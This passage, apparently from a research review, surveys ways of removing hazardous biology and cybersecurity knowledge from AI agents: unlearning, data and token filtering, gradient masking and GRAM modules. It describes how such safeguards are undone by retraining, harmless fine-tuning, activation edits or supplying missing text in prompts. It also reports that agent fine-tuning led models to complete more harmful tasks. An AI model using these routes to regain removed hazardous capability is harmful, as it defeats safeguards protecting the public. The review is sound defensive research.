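The last figure is much lower than the first but still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Easy questions may account for some of that gap. Among 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, so a model could have learned to pick long answers.

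Sondej and Yang also report that, across 50 runs, forgetting that happened before general performance fell by 0.1% survived retraining, but retraining reversed most of the forgetting after that point. They suggest that this explains Deeb and Roger's results, since those experiments allowed much more damage. But they found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, and all 50 runs used variants of CIR, so the pattern may not hold for other methods.

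Loss on Wikipedia text is also a narrow measure of damage. It could fail to show that a model has forgotten ordinary computer-security knowledge, as the overall MMLU score did with RMU. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model treated with CIR can still secure a server or operate a desktop.

CIR and UNDO seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether durable removal takes a lot of computation. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers tried to remove. Lee and colleagues removed Korean and multiplication, which are broad skills spread through a network, and measured how fast a model regained them when trained directly on the forgotten material. Sondej and Yang removed a few hundred short facts and retrained the model on different facts. CIR could therefore work well for isolated facts about attack tools but still fail to remove the general skill of finding weaknesses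 in code.

Sondej and Yang say that CIR doesn't suit tendencies such as deceptiveness. It treats common features as irrelevant, and the features behind a tendency are often common. Even for facts, forgetting may depend on the wording. Unlearning the Paris fact in English affected the German version 54% as strongly as the English one, but the Russian version only 16% and the Portuguese version 4%.

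### Harmless training can be enough

Someone who wants to recover the knowledge can choose training data for that purpose. Agent developers train models for other reasons, so they need to know whether ordinary training can undo unlearning by accident.

Further training can bring unlearned knowledge back in chat models. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and fine-tuned them on school mathematics or on sorting news stories by topic. The effects of both unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, weakened as training went on. RMU's effect was stronger at the start but faded faster.

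ILU adds a penalty during unlearning that makes the model less sensitive to later fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Using just one such task during unlearning also gave some protection against fine-tuning on others. Across six kinds of fine-tuning, ILU was on average 23% more robust than RMU.

The 2026 forum study that searched six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for a refusal direction also fine-tuned them on school mathematics and measured their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 73.2%. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original level. The version that combined RMU with ILU rose from 34.0% to 57.8%, so ILU limited the recovery but did not prevent it. A version trained to answer "I don't know" rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%, though its general ability was already poor.

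These scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge came back. The gradient-difference version's score rose by 28 points, but its MMLU score rose by 30, so the training may mainly have repaired a broken model. Two versions treated with NPO wrote incoherent text in answer to every question. The study also examined written answers after a different recovery technique and found sound reasoning in only 40–47% of the newly correct ones. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar result.

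The form of the training data may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's fictional authors. They compared two kinds of harmless training. The first used other questions about the same fictional authors, such as where each was born. The second used questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost identically to the forgotten questions. The second kind consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, even though the first contained those names.

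Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which relearning had been attributed to shared subject matter. When they gave each dataset the same number of training steps and compared the best results, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter facts, meaningless filler text restored the knowledge about as well as text about the books. They propose rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, which made relearning harder and reduced the damage to other abilities.

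If this applies to agents, the risk depends on the forget set. A forget set of questions and answers about hacking might have some protection because it looks little like a record of clicks, though the mathematics and news results show that a difference in form doesn't guarantee protection. A forget set of trajectories would be at greater risk, because ordinary trajectories share its format of screen, reasoning and action. Nobody has tested either prediction.

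### What agent training does to a model

The closest evidence comes from agents that never underwent unlearning. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models on harmless web-navigation demonstrations. The table shows each model before and after training.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
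|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, though the exact figures are uncertain because a second table in the paper gives 76.2% for the trained Llama model. Hahm and colleagues attribute the increase to weakened safety training, which fits Llama's results. But the other two models refused slightly more often after training and still completed two to four times as many harmful tasks, probably because they had become better at using websites. In tests of agents that write code, all five models the researchers trained, including two commercial ones, refused less often.

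So harmless agent training can weaken at least one safeguard, refusal, but it is unknown whether it also reverses unlearning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models on WMDP after training them on agent and tool-use data, but those models hadn't unlearned anything either. Apparently, no one has published an experiment that trains an unlearned model on ordinary interface tasks and then checks whether the hazardous knowledge returns.

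Such an experiment would need more than a count of harmful tasks completed, because Hahm and colleagues' results show that the count can rise through skill alone. Researchers could train the unlearned model and the original on the same trajectories, then ask both about hacking facts that the trajectories don't contain. They would also need a model that had never learned those facts, to see how much the training improves guessing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses such a control for a much simpler model, which stores facts as links between entities.

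Until someone runs that test, a cautious developer could unlearn after the interface training instead of before it, or test the model again once that training is finished. Unlearning last could damage the clicking and planning skills that the agent has just acquired. It also protects the model only until the next round of training, such as when a customer adapts an open-weight agent to its own software.

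## Keeping the knowledge out, or in removable parts, during pretraining

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge because the weights usually still hold it. A developer can avoid that problem during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The developer can leave the hazardous text out, or include it but confine what the model learns from it to weights that can be deleted later.

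All the evidence comes from text-only language models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Most of it concerns biology or medicine, and only one of the main experiments tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge.

### Training a model without biothreat papers

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted some of the models never to learn the biology that WMDP asks about. Their full filter has two stages:

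1. A program searches every document for 6,178 blocked terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The program drops those above a threshold.

The first stage flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training data. In the "strong" version, the researchers dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. In the "weak" version, they used the classifier only on the last 50 billion tokens, which were rich in scientific text, and it reduced the share of documents dropped there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

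Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. In a test that included ordinary web documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so it removes a lot of harmless science.

The table shows the models' scores. The multiple-choice column leaves out the WMDP questions that models can guess from the options alone. The ranking test compares the probabilities of the full answers, as Shone and Dunlap's test did. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

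| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, ranking | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the ranking test. They did better on multiple choice, probably because general test-taking tricks still work on some of the remaining questions. But the unfiltered model was only 11 points above guessing on the ranking test, so there wasn't much knowledge to keep out.

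Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in general average came from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The averages on the other three tests were almost the same, so the gain doesn't mean that filtering made the model smarter.

### Three hundred million tokens of retraining

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what filtering had kept out, training them for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on 24,453 hazardous-biology papers. The papers included those the WMDP experts had used to write the questions. This is a harsher test than retraining on some facts and asking about others, because the training text can contain the answers.

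*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. The comparison was with Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This matters for agents because their developers nearly always train the base model further. Directly altering the filtered models' internal activations was a surprisingly effective attack, raising their multiple-choice scores but not their ranking scores.

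The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not much training. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer, since even the harmless WMDP material took experts and a lot of money to assemble. This argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where descriptions of flaws and working attack code are often public so that administrators can protect their systems.

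### When the missing text is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. A test of this used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of the hazardous papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had just read the abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract, but when given it, they did well, as the unfiltered model did.

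An agent with web search could fetch such an abstract on its own, so it could use tools to recover filtered knowledge just as it could recover unlearned knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites this as a reason that safeguards built in during training offer only limited guarantees.

The test is easier than a real attack, though. The models received the right passage and only had to pick one of four answers. An agent attacking a server would have to work out what to search for, recognise a useful page, and combine several pages into a plan that works on that machine. Not knowing the subject could make each step harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

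Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who work on removable knowledge, told a reader who asked that such methods still help once a model can learn from its prompt. The model has to read a great deal of text to make up for what it lacks. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for that text, but this doesn't help with an open-weight agent.

Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering correctly even when they were given the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the hazardous papers and gave it the abstract.

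### Dropping words instead of documents

Filters that work on whole documents can discard useful text along with the harmful. If 40 words of a 1,000-word guide to running a web server explain how intruders exploit a bad setting, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole guide. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) dropped only the tokens that a classifier marked as unwanted. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

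Their simpler method, loss masking, lets the model read the marked tokens but never trains it to predict them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t k_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $k_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. In the server guide, the model would still learn to predict 960 words and would see the other 40 only as context. The second method, token removal, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

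In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens damaged medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but damaged biology knowledge less. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computation of a full training run to predict medical text as well as a model trained on filtered documents, and less than a seven-thousandth to match one trained with token removal. The models trained with token removal did little better than guessing on two medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects were unaffected.

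The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford retrained the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times as much, and document filtering 1.5 times as much. The last figure is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in the biology experiment. The two experiments compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently, but the model may also have learned a good deal from medical passages left in otherwise ordinary documents.

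A filtered model, like one that has undergone unlearning, may fail to recognise dangers it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models seem to have learned to notice unfamiliar material, which is easier than understanding it, and they were poor at telling two branches of medicine apart. Similarly, an agent might notice that a file concerns hacking but not know whether it is malware or a report about malware.

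### Reserving weights for one subject

Both kinds of filter depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped even a small share of their classifier's decisions, filtering became much less effective. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), who worked mainly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tried to make removal less sensitive to such errors. Their method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is called selective gradient masking.

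Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. The model then treats text differently according to its label:

| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved only |
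| Confidently something else | Off | General only |
| Uncertain | On | All |

In ordinary training, every weight moves according to its gradient, which shows how a change in that weight would affect the loss. For text on the unwanted subject, the method calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the general weights to zero. For example, if a general weight is 0.50, a reserved weight is 0.10, and the text would normally raise both by 0.02, the general weight stays at 0.50 and the reserved one rises to 0.12. The training in the second row of the table teaches the general weights to work without the reserved ones. When training ends, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

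Unlabelled text can still add knowledge of the unwanted subject to the general weights, but it adds surprisingly little, because it mostly changes the reserved weights once those have specialised. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish text instead, the unlabelled tokens would have had the full effect of training on 144 million tokens.

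The more realistic experiment removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed general learning by about 5%.

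Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it matched an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 50 |
| Filter that drops biology articles | 325 |
| Stricter filter | 350 |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 350 |

Deleting the reserved weights held up seven times as long as RMU and about as long as never showing the model the articles. These models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The researchers expect models with deleted weights to have the same weakness as filtered models when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

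### GRAM: a separate module for each kind of knowledge

Reserving one part of a model for an unwanted subject gives a developer two versions, one with knowledge of that subject and one without. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) uses a separate part for each of several subjects. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes it in detail.

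GRAM adds extra neurons to every MLP layer and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use category (a subject with both good and harmful uses). The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the general part, $E_i$ is the module for category $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Each batch of training text follows one of two routes:

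- For text from a dual-use category, the general part and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only with a set probability.
- For general text, the general weights always make the prediction and learn. Now and then a random module joins in, so that the model gets used to working with modules on or off.

Deleting a module after training removes its category of knowledge. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would need 16 separate runs.

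In the main experiment on the first route, the general weights still learned from about half of the dual-use batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. Roland and colleagues chose this probability as a compromise. A higher probability improves the model while the modules are on but leaves more knowledge behind when the modules are removed.

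The table shows compute ratios for a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dual-use subjects. A model's compute ratio is the fraction of training an ordinary model, trained on everything, needed to reach the same loss. For example, a ratio of 0.60 means the ordinary model reached that loss after 60% of its training. MaxEnt, an unlearning method from Yuan and colleagues, makes a finished model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the text it should forget.

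| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, while a little retraining almost completely reversed MaxEnt's forgetting. But even filtering left a ratio of 0.78 on topics the model had never read about, because all the stories share the same simple language. A method that matches filtering can therefore leave a model fairly capable in a subject that overlaps heavily with what it was allowed to learn.

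The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four real categories: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues again found that GRAM performed about as well as filtering, before and after retraining. They found the same for a simpler method, which trains a filtered model first and then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each category. GRAM did better than the adapters when several categories were switched on at once.

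GRAM was also better when half of the training text had no labels. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the ratio for the removed categories was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. On general text, GRAM's ratio was only slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

The retraining attack was very mild. It used about 500,000 tokens per category, about 1/600 of the amount used in the biology experiment, although it repeated them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker with more data to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering.

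They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Removal made the larger models lose a greater share of their effective training on the removed subjects. But the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, and a would-be attacker cares about absolute ability.

Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that isolates what a model learns from each source. A model trained this way matched an ordinary one on four general tests.

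### What security work could lose

All of these methods require the developer to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run begins. If a new kind of attack becomes a concern a year later, adding a module for it to the finished model won't remove the knowledge already in its weights. Unlearning can start from any existing model, and it is the only one of these options for models that people have already downloaded. The approaches can also work together. In the biology experiment, filtering followed by Circuit Breaking resisted attacks better than either did alone.

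Cybersecurity would be much harder to label than virology, because attackers and administrators use much of the same knowledge. The biology researchers didn't face this problem, and even used WMDP's cybersecurity texts as examples of documents their classifier should let through.

GRAM's cybersecurity module shows how broad such a category can become. It was trained on research papers about security and cryptography, but also about networking and operating systems in general, so deleting it would remove some knowledge that has little to do with attacks. Deletion would also leave behind any practical hacking advice from the web pages and code used to train the general weights. A developer could choose the text more carefully, but Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate subjects that overlap too much.

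A company that keeps control of its model could use GRAM to avoid part of this loss. It could leave the cybersecurity module on for vetted security teams and delete it for everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer who filters the training data could similarly train the missing text back into a copy for trusted users. Neither solution works for an open-weight release. Anyone can switch on a module that the developer leaves in, and deleting it takes it away from defenders as well as attackers.

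### None of these models worked as an agent

None of the researchers tested their models as agents. The biology models answered single questions and never went through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to chat, but the largest was tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured only text prediction, as did Roland and colleagues. None of the models could read a screenshot. The best would probably have failed almost every OSWorld task with or without the removed knowledge, so testing them as agents would have revealed little.

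Filtering would do nothing about harm that needs only ordinary skills or poor judgement, and most tasks in the benchmarks of harmful computer use involve harm of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

It is also unclear whether the removal would last through agent training. The biology models still lacked the filtered knowledge after training on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia articles don't give a model practice on a real machine. An agent that spends weeks solving tasks on Linux computers could learn some of what the filter kept out.

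Another difficulty with GRAM is that Roland and colleagues don't yet know how to do instruction tuning on a model with modules. In the children's-story experiment, when a random module was on for every batch of general text, the general weights came to rely on one. Deleting the modules then lowered the ratio on general stories to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. If a developer left the cybersecurity module on throughout an agent's training, the agent's ordinary skills might also come to depend on it, and deleting it could make the agent worse at clicking and typing.
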